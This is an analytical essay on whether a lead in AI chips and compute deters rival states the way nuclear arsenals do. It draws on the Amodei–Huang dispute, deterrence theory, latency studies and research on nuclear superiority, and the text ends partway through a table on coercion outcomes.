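# AI compute and nuclear deterrence: when a lead in chips deters a rival and when it does not

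## What a compute lead is and what deterrence means

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Specialised chips supply most of it. A state has a compute lead over a rival when it can use more of these chips, or better ones. Some strategists and AI executives compare the chips to nuclear weapons. Some also argue that a large and lasting compute lead would deter rival states, much as nuclear arsenals do.

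The comparison between AI chips and nuclear weapons became a public dispute in January 2026, when the United States was moving to let Nvidia, the largest supplier of AI chips, sell its H200 processor to China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called the idea "crazy" in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 20 January 2026). Six days later, as Fortune (2026) reported, he published a 20,000-word essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which repeated the comparison and added a seller who boasts that Boeing made the missile casings. He was mocking the argument that America wins whenever the world runs on American hardware.

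Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison between AI chips and nuclear weapons. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Pirate Wires (2026) dated to 15 April, he called the Boeing line "lunacy". Patel then tried a milder version, comparing compute to enriched uranium, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy". He called the nuclear comparison "stupid" in a guest lecture at Stanford University, according to an undated Tom's Hardware report, *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. Huang told the students that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs, the company's main type of AI chip), and that he recommends GPUs to his own children but does not recommend atomic bombs to anyone.

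Both men headed their companies when they spoke. Huang had run Nvidia since its founding in 1993; he lost the post in November 2026, as Bell (2026), in *Jensen Huang is out as NVIDIA CEO*, reported, and had it back within two weeks, according to Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia reverses course, reinstating Jensen Huang as CEO*. Neither is a neutral witness. Nvidia earns money from the sales in dispute, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would get the chips. (Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).)

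Despite the insults, Huang and Amodei share a goal. Huang told Patel that the United States should always be first and always have more compute, and Amodei wants the same. Amodei believes that China is several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, that powerful AI will very likely arrive within those years, and that selling China chips now would throw away the advantage. Huang replies that China already has all the compute it needs for the dangers people worry about, so withholding more achieves little. Patel objected that no such threshold exists, because every extra chip helps to train a better model or run more copies of it. If Huang is right that danger begins at a fixed amount of compute, a lead matters much less once the rival has passed that amount, however far ahead the leader remains.

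### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip carries out enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Developers use these chips for training and inference. In training, they feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well. In inference, they or their customers run the finished model to answer a question, write a program or do some other task. A training run uses compute once, but every later use of the model requires additional compute.

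Training and inference make different demands on hardware. During a large training run the chips exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in a cluster, a group of chips linked by very fast connections. Inference divides easily into separate jobs, so chips in distant buildings can share the work. Patel gave Huang the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced days earlier and withheld from public release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Patel said that China might well train an equivalent, but that an attacker with a million copies of such a model is far more dangerous than one with a thousand.

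Analysts can measure a compute lead by a country's total compute, its largest single cluster or the quality of its chips, and a country that leads on one measure may not lead on the others.

A national total adds up the processing power of all the chips a state can use. These totals are rough. Patel cited estimates that China has a tenth of America's processing power, while Huang said in the same conversation that the United States has a hundred times more than anywhere else. Neither gave a source. One difficulty is deciding which chips to count. Elly Rostoum recalls in a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) that Washington considered letting the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips a year. American officials concentrated on where the chips would be, who would operate them and what obligations would come with them. Chips in the Gulf run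 by American operators might belong in the American total, the Emirati total or neither. The total also depends on electricity, because chips without power can't be used. Rostoum warns that American data centres wait years for a grid connection, and Huang says that China has energy to spare.

A count of chips means little without a measure of their quality, which includes speed, memory, energy use and bandwidth, the rate at which data move between the memory and the processor. On these measures Patel put the 910C, a leading chip from the Chinese company Huawei, at between a third and a half of Nvidia's H200. Huang replied that the Chinese simply use twice as many, but that works only if Huawei can make enough of them. According to CEPA, an American official estimated in mid-2025 that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, and the company aims to make 600,000 of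 the 910C in 2026. At Patel's ratio, those 600,000 would match 200,000 to 300,000 H200s, well below what the Emirates alone might have imported in a year. This comparison is rough and leaves out China's other chipmakers and any chips China buys or smuggles from abroad.

The largest single cluster matters most for training, so a state with less total compute can partly compensate by concentrating its chips. Suppose one country has ten million chips, split evenly among ten companies with one cluster each, and its rival has one million chips of the same quality in a single cluster. The first country has ten times as many chips in total, but its largest cluster is no bigger than its rival's. Each could train a model of the same size, though the first could then run ten times as many copies. Huang made a similar point when he told Patel that China has plenty of compute to pool if it wants to.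 Anyone who claims that a compute lead deters should therefore specify which lead, because a threat that depends on having the best model requires a lead in clusters and chip quality, while one that depends on running vast numbers of copies requires a lead in the national total.

### Deterrence and related terms

Most deterrence vocabulary comes from American strategists of the early nuclear age, especially the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Deterrence means keeping a rival from taking an action by making it expect that the action will fail or bring it more harm than benefit. A landowner practises deterrence, for example, when she puts up a sign warning drivers not to park in her yard.

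Schelling coined the word compellence for using threats to make a rival change what it is already doing. If a driver ignores a landowner's no-parking sign and she clamps his car until he pays and leaves, she is compelling him. Deterrence protects the existing state of affairs and succeeds when nothing happens, while compellence succeeds only when the other side visibly gives way.

Snyder distinguished two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm someone if they act. The driver can park, but he will get a fine. Deterrence by denial means making the action unlikely to succeed. If the landowner puts a steel post across the entrance, the driver stays away because he cannot get in, and she does not need to threaten him.

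Second-strike capability means having forces that survive an enemy's first attack and can still retaliate. An employee with proof of her employer's fraud is in a similar position if she has left a copy with a lawyer. Her employer gains nothing by stealing the original, since the copy would still reach the police. Without the copy, her threat to report him would give him a reason to act against her first.

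A threat deters only if several conditions hold at once. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes these conditions from Schelling. The rival must understand the threat, value what it puts at risk, and believe that the other side would carry it out. The rival must also believe that it will be spared if it complies. This last condition is the easiest to forget. If a landowner clamped every car that passed her gate, drivers would have no reason to obey her no-parking sign.

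### Four claims in one comparison

People who liken AI chips to nuclear weapons may be making any of four claims:

1. A compute lead deters a rival.
2. Withholding chips from a rival resembles withholding uranium.
3. Rivals can deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage.
4. AI may weaken the nuclear deterrence that already exists.

The question to settle is whether a compute lead deters. Uranium, sabotage and the safety of nuclear forces matter where they change the answer.

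Amodei's remark at Davos was about supply. He objected to the sale of a dangerous input, and the uranium comparison that Patel put to Huang has the same logic: a state that controls a scarce material can stop others from building what the material makes possible. The comparison has some basis, since chips are physical objects and few companies can make the best ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) also reports limits to the comparison from earlier work on the control of compute. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder for inspectors to detect. And a developer can release a trained model's parameters for anybody to copy, which has no direct nuclear parallel.

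Even if chips were exactly like uranium, that would not prove that withholding them deters a rival. Deterrence works by influencing the rival's choices. A state that withholds chips whatever its rival does takes away a capability but gives the rival no reason to choose one course over another. Chip controls, some of which are already in force, can deter only if they depend on what the rival does. Denying a country chips also differs from deterrence by denial, in which the rival decides against a particular action, such as a cyberattack or an invasion, because it concludes that the action would fail.

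Elsewhere in his essay, Amodei comes closer to a claim about deterrence when he writes that democracies with a clear predominance in powerful AI could both defend themselves against autocracies and contain them. He does not say what threat they would use to contain autocracies or which actions it would prevent, and both questions need an answer. Lonergan separates deterring a rival from developing an AI capability from deterring its use of one. She expects the development of some future superintelligent system to be much harder to deter, because the state making the threat could hardly describe what it was forbidding or tell when the rival was about to achieve it. A rival that expected an enormous advantage might also accept almost any punishment to develop the system.

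Huang's argument about a billion owners of graphics cards is a fair reply to anybody who thinks that a single chip is like a bomb. But it has no bearing on whether an advantage of several million chips gives a government something to threaten with.

The best-known version of the claim about sabotage is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. The threat depends on having the means of sabotage, so a state with little compute could make it, and the state in the lead would be among its targets.

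Amodei worries that powerful AI could undermine existing nuclear deterrence by finding and striking nuclear submarines, manipulating the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disabling the satellites that detect launches. He is unsure that any of this is feasible but thinks the stakes are too high to assume it isn't. Lonergan counters with the work of Edward Geist, who argues that AI may make hidden forces harder to find by helping states deceive one another. If Amodei's fear came true, a compute lead would become much more frightening, because it might support counterforce, an attack on an enemy's weapons to prevent their use. Deterrence could then fail, because a frightened rival might strike while its own forces still worked.

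### How scholars have used the comparison

Researchers had been drawing on nuclear history for years before the two executives quarreled. Hatz, a political scientist at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language studies that draw lessons for governing AI from the nuclear domain, and reviewed 43 of them. She sorted them by the problem they address: the early governance of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

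These authors compare AI chips to nuclear weapons because both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a global scale, but very few think the two are strictly alike. They concede many differences, including that software is intangible, AI progresses quickly, and private companies play the leading role. Many avoid the phrase "arms race" for AI competition as a whole because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy.

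Writers on AI often draw warnings from nuclear history. One example in Hatz is the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place dangerous nuclear activities under international control. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will see AI proposals that lock in one country's lead in the same way. They argue that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons became possible only after the superpowers had become vulnerable to each other. Other researchers find that the International Atomic Energy Agency is a poor model for AI, because inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than software.

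Hatz defends the comparison against critics who dismiss it because the two technologies differ. She argues that it supplies concepts and makes bold proposals easier to discuss, and that where a nuclear policy would fail for AI, the reasons for the failure are instructive. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it does little to support the prediction that a compute lead will deter because nuclear weapons did. That prediction depends on the conditions behind nuclear deterrence also holding for compute, and the differences between the two technologies are evidence against that.

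The works on deterrence that Hatz describes do not make the prediction. She discusses MAIM, which depends on mutual vulnerability, and a study by Baum and colleagues, who suggest that rival AI powers could coexist in relative peace if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Neither relies on one side being ahead. The prediction may be missing partly because Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, which could easily exclude an argument about national advantage.

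## The case that a compute lead deters

People who claim that a compute lead deters rarely spell out how. Written out step by step, their argument would run like this:

1. More compute gives a state better AI systems, or more copies of them.
2. Those systems give the state military and economic power.
3. Its rival can see this.
4. The rival believes that the state would use the power against some particular action.
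5. The lead lasts long enough to affect the rival's plans.
6. Therefore the rival refrains from the action.

The conclusion also requires that the rival expect to be worse off if it acts than if it holds back, which the five premises leave out. A government that thinks it would fall if Taiwan declared independence might accept terrible losses to prevent that. Holding back also becomes worse for the rival if the lead is growing, because a rival that expects to be weaker next year has a reason to act now. So a long lead supports premise 5 but can weaken the step from the premises to the conclusion.

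Mateusz, writing at the research group Convergence Analysis, found similar gaps in a related argument, that the United States should race to build powerful AI first. It claims that AI could let a superpower dominate the world, that American dominance would be good, that the United States can get such AI soon enough, and that racing is still the best policy after rivals react. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and assume the others. They mostly advise getting ahead and say little about how a country would use its lead. This is a serious omission for deterrence, because premise 4 of the deterrence argument is about how the lead would be used.

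### Who asserts which premise

American defence planners linked AI to deterrence long before the dispute over chips. In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel began searching for a "third offset strategy". In the 1950s the United States had used nuclear weapons to offset the larger Soviet army, and in the 1970s and 1980s it had developed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors for the same purpose. By 2014 China and Russia had guided weapons of their own. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, looked for the next advantage in AI and autonomous machines. He wanted to strengthen conventional deterrence, so that neither country would think it could win a war against American forces or allies.

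Work had a specific action in mind, but he and Hagel said little about compute. They also questioned how long any advantage would last, since much of the technology came from companies that sell to everybody. The Pentagon dropped the "third offset" label after the administration changed in 2017. Work later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which recommended in 2021 that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

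Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of what a technological lead can do. He estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. He says the leading country could find hidden submarines, sabotage missile launchers with tiny drones and shoot down any missiles the enemy still fired.

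The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead wins battles but poor evidence that it deters. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 although the United States was far stronger, and stayed for months while the coalition assembled an army nearby and set a deadline for withdrawal. Perhaps Saddam Hussein doubted that the Americans would fight, in which case the argument fails at premise 4, or underestimated what their weapons could do, in which case it fails at premise 3.

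Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to bargain with China. Once it is clear that the United States will win, it would offer non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for rules on safety and against the spread of dangerous AI. He expects China to accept because it will know it can't win. But he concedes that the incentives to strike first will be "tremendous", at least initially. His case does not depend on a secure compute lead. In 2024 he thought China might well make enough chips for the largest clusters within a few years and outbuild the United States in electricity, so he put more weight on stopping Chinese spies from stealing algorithms. He has since founded an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI.

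In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would threaten adversaries with its military superiority and offer countries that supported it a share in the benefits of powerful AI. Eventually even the worst adversaries would prefer to stop competing so that they could receive the benefits and "not fight a superior foe". Amodei thought a temporary advantage might be enough, because the coalition might be able to make it last.

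In his January 2026 essay, Amodei was blunter about force, arguing that democracies can ultimately answer threats from autocracies only if they "match and outclass them militarily". But he expected the head start from chips to last only a few years, because China will eventually make its own. Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he took Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as proof that AI models are now tools of "national strategic consequence". But he thought the best analogy for regulators at the current stage was cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and that the most powerful systems might later resemble weaponisable nuclear material. So even for Amodei, who likened chip sales to arming North Korea, premise 2 is largely a forecast.

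The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, makes one of the fuller cases for premise 1 in *Global Compute and National Security* (2025). CNAS argues that the country with the most compute can train the best models, run them at scale and carry out the experiments that lead to further improvements. The power it describes is mostly influence. A country that supplies the world with compute can shape the rules for using it and crowd out China's technology. CNAS does not name an action that China would give up as a result, and it warns that the American lead may be "short-lived". CNAS sells no chips or models, but its donors include technology and defence companies.

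Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May that describes two possible futures, comes closest to making the complete argument. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It claims that a government can field a new AI capability within weeks. As a sign that people in China have noticed the lead, it quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared Mythos Preview to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" and his own country's tools to swords. Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities. In the better of the two futures, America's overwhelming advantage is then "a powerful deterrent to aggression".

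Anthropic does not say who the aggressor would be, who would be attacked, or how the United States would respond. The sentence follows a passage on keeping Chinese hackers out of American networks, so it probably refers to cyberattacks. The paper gives little basis for its claim about deterrence, and the claim may not matter much to Anthropic, since its main aim in the paper is to win support for tighter controls.

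Anthropic's own figures also show how loosely chips and models are connected. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security policy, told a Senate committee in written testimony in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025). In July 2026, he put the American lead in models at six to nine months, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). He thought it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An enormous lead in chip production has therefore produced a lead of less than a year in models, and this smaller lead is the relevant one if the rival fears better models.

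Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the claim that armed forces can adopt AI in weeks. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he argues that electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communication, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons. Ding accepts that AI could be different if it speeds up its own development, but he expects armies to need time to reorganise around it. His objection is especially damaging when combined with Amodei's estimate of the chip lead. If the lead lasts a few years and the military benefits take ten, the lead could end before it deters the rival.

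Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, and The Decoder reports that critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. It also has government customers, including the Pentagon, with which it signed a $200 million contract. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites June 2026 reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. But the government does not always favour the company. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

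Alex Karp has an even plainer interest in the argument, because he runs Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the American military. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), written with Nicholas Zamiska, he claims that the atomic age of deterrence is ending and an era of deterrence built on AI is about to begin. Karp wants Silicon Valley's engineers to build AI weapons and the software behind them. His claim is about weapons, so it supports the case for a compute lead only if more chips produce better weapons.

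The table sorts these proponents by premise. "Assumed" means the argument depends on the premise but the proponent gives little or no support for it.

| Proponent | 1. Compute gives better AI | 2. AI gives power | 3. Rival sees it | 4. Rival expects its use | 5. Lead lasts | Action to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third offset (2014) | Not discussed | Asserted | Assumed | Assumed | Doubtful | Conventional attack on American forces or allies |
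| Situational Awareness (2024) | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted | Assumed | Only with much better security | Competing for superintelligence |
| Amodei (2024–2026) | Asserted | Asserted | Assumed | Assumed | A few years | Competing with or attacking democracies |
| Karp (2025) | Not discussed | Asserted | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | None in particular |
| CNAS (2025) | Asserted | Asserted | Assumed | Assumed | Doubtful | None |
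| Anthropic (2026) | Asserted | Asserted | Some evidence | Assumed | Only with tighter controls | "Aggression" |

All six assume premise 4. The rival must believe something different under that premise depending on whether the lead deters by making an attack fail, by threatening retaliation, or by giving the leader a reserve to use in a crisis.

### Making an attack fail

The obvious use of deterrence by denial is to prevent an invasion of Taiwan. Amodei writes that drones would likely be key to defending the island, and that powerful AI could improve their design, speed up their manufacture and protect them from electronic attack. He also thinks only a defender with comparable AI could match an attacker's drones in quality or number. A Chinese government that expected to lose most of its landing ships would have a strong reason not to invade.

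But a compute lead would help stop the landing ships only if it had already been turned into drones and other equipment on or near the island, with people who know how to use them. If the United States had ten times China's compute but Taiwan had few drones, China would have little reason to expect an invasion to fail. None of the six proponents claims that a compute lead alone would deter an invasion. *Situational Awareness* treats Taiwan as a source of danger, because the race for AI may peak just when China is ready to invade. Aschenbrenner asks readers to imagine that most of the world's uranium had been in Berlin in 1960.

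Denial looks more promising against cyberattacks, at least at first. Anthropic reports that with access to Mythos Preview, the developers of the Firefox web browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Once defenders repair a flaw, Chinese hackers can no longer use it. Premise 4 is also easy to satisfy, since few would doubt that a country will fix its own software.

A failed invasion means thousands of deaths and perhaps the end of a government, so a high chance of failure is a powerful reason not to try. But hackers lose little when they fail, and one who can't get into a network can try another the same afternoon. Better defences would therefore reduce the damage from cyberattacks without necessarily persuading anyone to stop.

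Denial in cyberspace may not require a lead, either. Ding, in ChinAI, is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and points out that many of Mozilla's systems turned out to be fairly secure already. If the same model helps defenders more than attackers, a country needs access to a good model to protect itself, but not necessarily a better one than China's.

### Threatening to answer an attack

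Deterrence by punishment needs a threat of the form "if you do this, we will do that". The proponents describe many frightening capabilities that could serve as the punishment. *Situational Awareness* alone describes hacking that shuts down entire armed forces and drone swarms that threaten every enemy leader with instant death. With such weapons, the United States could promise a crushing response to an invasion of Taiwan or an attack on its power grid. But Aschenbrenner doesn't connect the weapons to either event, and Amodei doesn't specify when the coalition would use its stick, so a rival can't tell which actions to avoid.

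Both men do single out one action, competition in AI. Amodei wants adversaries to give up competing with democracies, and Aschenbrenner wants China to negotiate once it has plainly lost. Anthropic also expects a lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. But China is already building advanced AI, so making it stop or change course would be compellence, which is harder than deterrence because China would have to back down in public.

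Using a lead to prevent a race would also be odd, because the United States would have to win most of the race first. A rival that saw this coming might speed up its own AI development. Mateusz points to the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which led the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. The physicist Max Tegmark goes further in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling the entente strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests.

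How much this objection matters depends on whether China would race anyway. Anthropic says Beijing is highly motivated to lead and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors. Mateusz accepts that AI is a major Chinese priority, but found in early 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party seemed mostly interested in specific applications and had no clear position on seeking AI that could dominate the world. Both may be right, since a country might invest heavily in chips only for ordinary economic and military advantages. Even so, it could start a crash programme if it thought the United States was about to become unbeatable.

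The threat of punishment also deters a rival only if it believes it will be spared when it complies. Aschenbrenner's deal includes a guarantee of non-interference, which meets this requirement on paper. Amodei, though, wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises, without quite endorsing it, the view that people cannot accept autocracy once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader who read this might conclude that an America with a decisive lead would undermine his government whatever he did. He would then have no reason to comply, and a good reason to catch up or strike early.

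### Civilian chips as a reserve

A compute lead might also deter through latent capacity, the ability to turn civilian chips to military work in a crisis. In a war, a government could take over some of these chips and use them to search for flaws in enemy software, plan operations or design weapons. The rival would then have to consider what the leader could do after a few months of fighting as well as on the first day.

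None of the six proponents makes this argument in full, but they supply parts of it. Amodei worries that undemocratic governments could expropriate large data centres on their soil and use the AI inside for their own ends. An American president could presumably do the same. If a military can field new capabilities within weeks, as Anthropic claims, the reserve would be quick to mobilise.

Political scientists have studied a similar situation called nuclear latency, in which a state has the technical capacity to build nuclear weapons but has not built them. Japan, Germany and Brazil are in this position. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Influence Without Arms* (2024), argues that latency can deter in several ways. A state can threaten to build the bomb if a rival becomes too aggressive. It can threaten to finish a bomb during a war and use it then. Or the rival may be unsure whether the state already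 has one.

Each of these has a counterpart in compute. The United States could warn that it would shift civilian chips to military projects if China blockaded Taiwan. China might fear that a long war would give the Americans time to do so. And since the same chips can serve a bank or an air force, China could never be sure how many were already doing military work. Latent capacity would deter long conflicts better than short ones, because a six-month blockade would give the United States time to convert its chips, but a two-week seizure of Taiwan would not.

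Fuhrmann also finds that latency can cause conflict and arms races. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because it feared what Iraq would later do with it. A rival might attack civilian compute for the same reason, especially if converting it to military use took long enough for the rival to interrupt.

Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) studies states that used the possibility of building a bomb to extract concessions from stronger powers. He finds that more nuclear capacity does not always bring more leverage. A state needs enough to make its threat to build a bomb believable, but not so much that nobody trusts its promise to refrain. Its leverage is greatest around when it becomes able to produce the nuclear material for a weapon. A country with a huge compute lead would be well past any comparable point. It could easily threaten to use its chips for war, but would struggle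 to convince others that it wouldn't, because an inspector could count every chip and still not know what the chips were computing.

The United States also differs from most of the states in these studies, which had no nuclear weapons when they relied on latency. The United States and China both have nuclear arsenals, which already give each a reason to avoid all-out war with the other. A reserve of compute would add most to deterrence where nuclear threats are hard to believe. Amodei suspects that this gap in nuclear deterrence could be large, because he is unsure that a democracy would use nuclear weapons against an invading drone swarm, even one with a substantial chance of conquering it.

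## Why nuclear weapons deter, and what the American monopoly achieved

Amodei's worry about the drone swarm is that an enemy might not believe a nuclear threat. Nuclear deterrence depends on four conditions: the harm is vast and beyond doubt, the weapons survive attack, the threat to use them is believable enough, and a rival's progress does not make old warheads harmless. To deter in the same way, a compute lead would have to meet all four, or meet some so well that it could do without the rest.

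### The conditions of nuclear deterrence

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed everyone what a single bomb could do to a city. A hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, more than 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, as the historian David Holloway recounts in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*. That March, Winston Churchill wrote to President Dwight Eisenhower that four or five of the latest bombs would kill several million people in London. Holloway argues that by the mid-1950s the leaders of every nuclear state knew that nuclear war was unacceptable, that the others knew this too, and that the others knew they knew it.

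Defences do little to reduce the harm from a nuclear attack. Shooting down nine bombers out of ten would have been an excellent result in the Second World War, but if the tenth carried a hydrogen bomb, it would still destroy a city.

The survival of nuclear weapons matters because an enemy who could destroy them on the ground would be tempted to strike first. Nuclear states therefore hide missiles in submarines, move them on trucks or bury them in concrete silos. Only a small part of the arsenal has to survive, since a few dozen warheads can do more damage than almost any government would accept.

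A nuclear threat is easiest to believe when the survival of the country making it is at stake. It is harder to believe when made to protect an ally, and Europeans spent much of the Cold War asking whether an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris. Schelling answered that the threat could work even if the president did not intend to, because a crisis between two nuclear states may get out of control through an accident, a misread signal or a commander acting alone. He called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Even a small chance is frightening because the harm would be so large.

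The last condition is easy to overlook because warheads have always met it. A bomb built in 1960 can still destroy a city today if its owner maintains it. The Soviet Union later built better tanks, better aircraft and much larger bombs, but none of them protected Moscow from the warheads America already had. Most military advantages don't last as long. The best fighter aircraft is outclassed 20 years later, and breaking a code stops being useful once the enemy changes it. An old warhead could also lose its value if a rival learned to intercept nearly every missile, or to find and destroy the missiles before launch. During the Cold War, neither superpower became confident enough that it could do either to risk a war.

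### A simple inequality

Suppose a rival is thinking of taking some forbidden action. Let G be what it would gain, C the harm it would suffer if the other side carried out its threat, and q the chance, as the rival sees it, that this would happen. The threat deters the rival when

q × C > G.

If the rival's gain is worth 10 on some scale and the harm from punishment is 1,000, the threat works as soon as the rival puts the chance of punishment above 1%. If the harm is only 20, the chance has to exceed 50%. A nuclear state can therefore deter with a threat it would probably never carry out, while a state with the milder punishment has to convince its rival that it is more likely than not to inflict it.

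The formula is useful mainly for showing what an argument about deterrence has to establish, and it leaves out a good deal. All three quantities are the rival's estimates. A government can estimate the harm from a nuclear bomb from photographs of Hiroshima, but it must guess the harm from a weapon that nobody has used.

The gain also depends on what the rival expects if it does nothing. Suppose a government is content with its position and would gain 10 by seizing a piece of territory. If it comes to believe that it will lose 40 by waiting, G rises to 50, although the territory is worth no more than before. With a harm of 1,000, the chance of punishment must now exceed 5% instead of 1% to deter it.

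The formula assumes, too, that the rival will be safe if it complies. Suppose it thinks there is a chance r that the other side will attack it anyway. Acting then brings G − q × C, while holding back brings −r × C, so the threat deters only when

(q − r) × C > G.

Suppose a rival would gain 10 from a forbidden act, would suffer a harm of 1,000 if attacked, and faces a 3% chance of attack if it acts. If complying would keep it safe, acting adds an expected harm of 30, which exceeds the gain, so the threat works. If the rival sees a 2.5% chance of attack even when it complies, acting adds only half a percentage point of risk and an expected harm of 5, so the threat fails. A state that frightens its rival more without also reassuring it may therefore deter it less.

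Threatening a more terrible punishment makes the threat less credible in a minor dispute, because it is harder to believe that a state would carry it out. A rival can therefore take a series of small steps, none of which would provoke a war. It can also wait until the other side loses its advantage, so a threat that prevents an invasion this year may only postpone it if that advantage is temporary.

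Finally, the inequality describes the incentives of a rival that calmly weighs gains and losses, the kind that deterrence is most likely to influence. Governments do not calculate like this, because their leaders gamble, misread each other and listen to advisers who disagree.

### Whether superiority matters

Once C is far larger than G, extra warheads add little. This argument for sufficiency is almost as old as the bomb. In a 1946 passage quoted by the Modern War Institute, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that armed forces had so far existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on" their "chief purpose must be to avert them." Brodie reasoned that if 2,000 bombs were enough to wreck either country's economy, it would hardly matter that one side had 6,000.

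The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Jervis developed this idea into the theory of the nuclear revolution. Once both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can win a war without suffering unbearable damage, so the side with more warheads cannot use its surplus to get its way. Huang makes the same kind of argument about sufficiency when he claims that China already has all the compute it needs.

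If the theory is right, rational states should not care who has the larger arsenal. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites research finding that states care a great deal and have constantly tried to cancel their rivals' advantages and make enemy forces easier to destroy. This is evidence against the theory as a description of how governments behave, but it does not prove that governments were right to spend the money.

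Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that superiority does bring an advantage. He treats a nuclear crisis as a contest in taking risks, in which the danger of war grows until one side backs down. The state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can hold out a little longer. In the inequality, superiority raises q, because the weaker side can see that its opponent has less to fear from fighting.

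Kroenig examined 26 disputes between pairs of nuclear states from 1946 to 2001 and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to win. His data listed each dispute twice, once from each side, which makes 26 cases look like 52 unless the statistics allow for it. He tried to allow for it, but an error in his data grouped the entries wrongly. In *Survivability not Superiority* (2013), Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev corrected the error and reran the analysis with a method better suited to small samples. The probability of seeing so strong a pattern by luck rose from about 0.3% to about 7%, above the 5% threshold researchers usually use.

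Higgins and colleagues also questioned some of the cases. Kroenig had counted the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as a dispute between the United States and the Soviet Union, although the Americans only provided transport for Belgian paratroopers and had no direct dealings with Soviet forces. In the corrected data, states with a secure second-strike capability did better in crises, which fits the emphasis Brodie's successors put on survival. But Higgins and colleagues warn against relying heavily on so few cases, and that warning applies to their own finding too.

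Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Standoffs* (2017), used a larger set of cases to ask whether nuclear weapons help a state coerce others. They studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded that another change its behavior and threatened force if it refused. Several states sometimes made a demand jointly, so these episodes produced 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

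| Challenger's position | Threats that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons | 20% |
| Had no nuclear weapons | 32% |
| Had nuclear weapons and the target had none | 16% |
| All other cases | 33% |

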